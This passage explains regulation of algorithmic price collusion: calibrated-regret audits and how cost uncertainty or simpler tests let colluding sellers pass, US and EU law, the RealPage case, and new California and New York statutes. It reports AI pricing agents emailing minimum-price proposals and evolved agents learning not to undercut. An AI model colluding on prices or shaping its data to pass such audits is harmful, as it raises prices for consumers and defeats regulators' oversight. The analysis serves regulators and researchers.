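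A simpler test would compare the seller only with the best single choice for all rounds, but it would miss some cases in which a seller holds back. Suppose a firm's rival produces 20 units in half the rounds and 60 in the other half, and the firm responds with 40 and 30. It earns 1,650 on average, more than the 1,600 it would earn from the best fixed output, so it passes the simpler test. But it would have earned more by producing 50 units whenever its rival produced 20, and calibrated regret detects this. Hartline, Wang and Zhang (2025) prove in *Regulation of Algorithmic Collusion, Refined* that one seller can manipulate certain algorithms into charging high prices that benefit both sellers, while both pass the simpler test.

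The audit also has to estimate what other prices would have earned. The 2024 version required sellers to charge every possible price with some probability. The refined version drops this requirement and assumes the highest regret consistent with the data. A seller therefore has to show that its untried prices would not have been much more profitable.

The audit's main weakness is that it depends on the seller's costs. If an auditor in the Cournot market believes that a firm's unit cost is 30 higher than it is, the firm's best response to a rival producing 30 units appears to be (90 − 30)/2 = 30, and the monopoly outcome looks competitive. Hartline and colleagues show this with Q-learning sellers, whose regret was high when the auditor knew their costs precisely but low when the auditor allowed for much higher costs. The researchers recommend investigating which costs are reasonable in the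 industry, which makes the audit slower and less automatic.

The audit doesn't have to determine whether high prices come from threats or from poor learning, because a firm fails in either case. But it passes high prices when each seller's price is its best response to the others, including a Nash price well above cost. *Dynamic Pricing Algorithms, Consumer Harm, and Regulatory Response* (2022) argues that pricing algorithms can raise prices in competitive markets too, and that antitrust law can't solve that problem.

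The result applies only to the period that produced the data, so the authority has to repeat the audit if the seller's agents keep evolving. A deployer that discards variants with high regret may also select variants that only appear to have high costs.

### What competition law reaches

Hartline and colleagues explain that liability for collusion in the United States requires overt communication. In the European Union, Article 101 of the Treaty on the Functioning of the European Union prohibits agreements and "concerted practices" that restrict competition. Firms may still adapt independently to what competitors do or are likely to do, according to Löfström and colleagues. *Collusive Outcomes Without Collusion* (2024) argues that high prices alone don't prove collusion, so an authority needs other evidence, such as information about how the algorithm works.

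Courts have a practical reason to require more than high prices as proof of collusion. A shop can't ignore a rival's visible price, and a court that ordered it to charge the competitive price would have to work out what that price was.

Agents that email each other proposals for a minimum price, as in the vending-machine simulation, leave the kind of record that courts and regulators look for. But if separate agents settle on high prices without communicating, neither the American nor the European rule clearly applies.

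The difficult cases in between often involve a common supplier. The US Department of Justice sued RealPage in 2024, alleging that landlords used its rent-setting software to share confidential information. The later settlement targeted the use of competitors' non-public data. Keppo and colleagues say their experiment on unequal information supports the theory behind the case. The support is indirect, because they hid ordinary price histories from one seller and did not test the pooling of confidential data. Grondin and colleagues cite a 2024 brief in which the Federal Trade Commission argues that existing law already covers competitors who use the same pretrained algorithm or agree on its settings.

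Two states passed laws on shared pricing software in 2025:

| | California, Assembly Bill 325 | New York, amendment to its antitrust law |
|---|---|---|
| In force since | January 2026 | December 2025 |
| Market | Any product or service | Residential rents |
| Software covered | Used by two or more parties and uses competitors' data to influence prices or terms | Collects data from two or more landlords, processes it and recommends rents or terms |
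| Main prohibition | Using or supplying it as part of an agreement to restrain trade, or coercing others to adopt its prices | Knowingly or recklessly setting rents on its recommendations |

California also made it easier to sue, because the complaint no longer has to include facts that tend to rule out independent action. The plaintiff still has to prove an agreement or coercion. A supplier could therefore face legal risk in California if it sells competing shops a pricing agent evolved on their joint profit, especially if the shops know how it works. Neither law covers separately evolved agents that share no software or data.

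When an agent breaks the law, its deployer is the most likely to be held responsible. The European Commission's 2023 guidelines on cooperation between competitors treat a pricing algorithm as under the firm's control, much like an employee, so the firm can't escape liability by blaming it. California's Assembly Bill 316, passed in 2025, prevents anyone who developed, modified or used an AI system from arguing in defence that the system caused the harm autonomously.

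These rules assign responsibility for illegal conduct, but they don't make tacit collusion illegal. Löfström and colleagues mention a proposal to sue owners for negligently failing to understand what their algorithms were doing. They doubt this would be easy, because owners often can't explain how a complex model reaches its decisions. An evolutionary loop may leave clearer evidence than the model. The deployer chose the measure of success, and saved prompts can show when advice to avoid undercutting first appeared and whether anyone read it before copying it.
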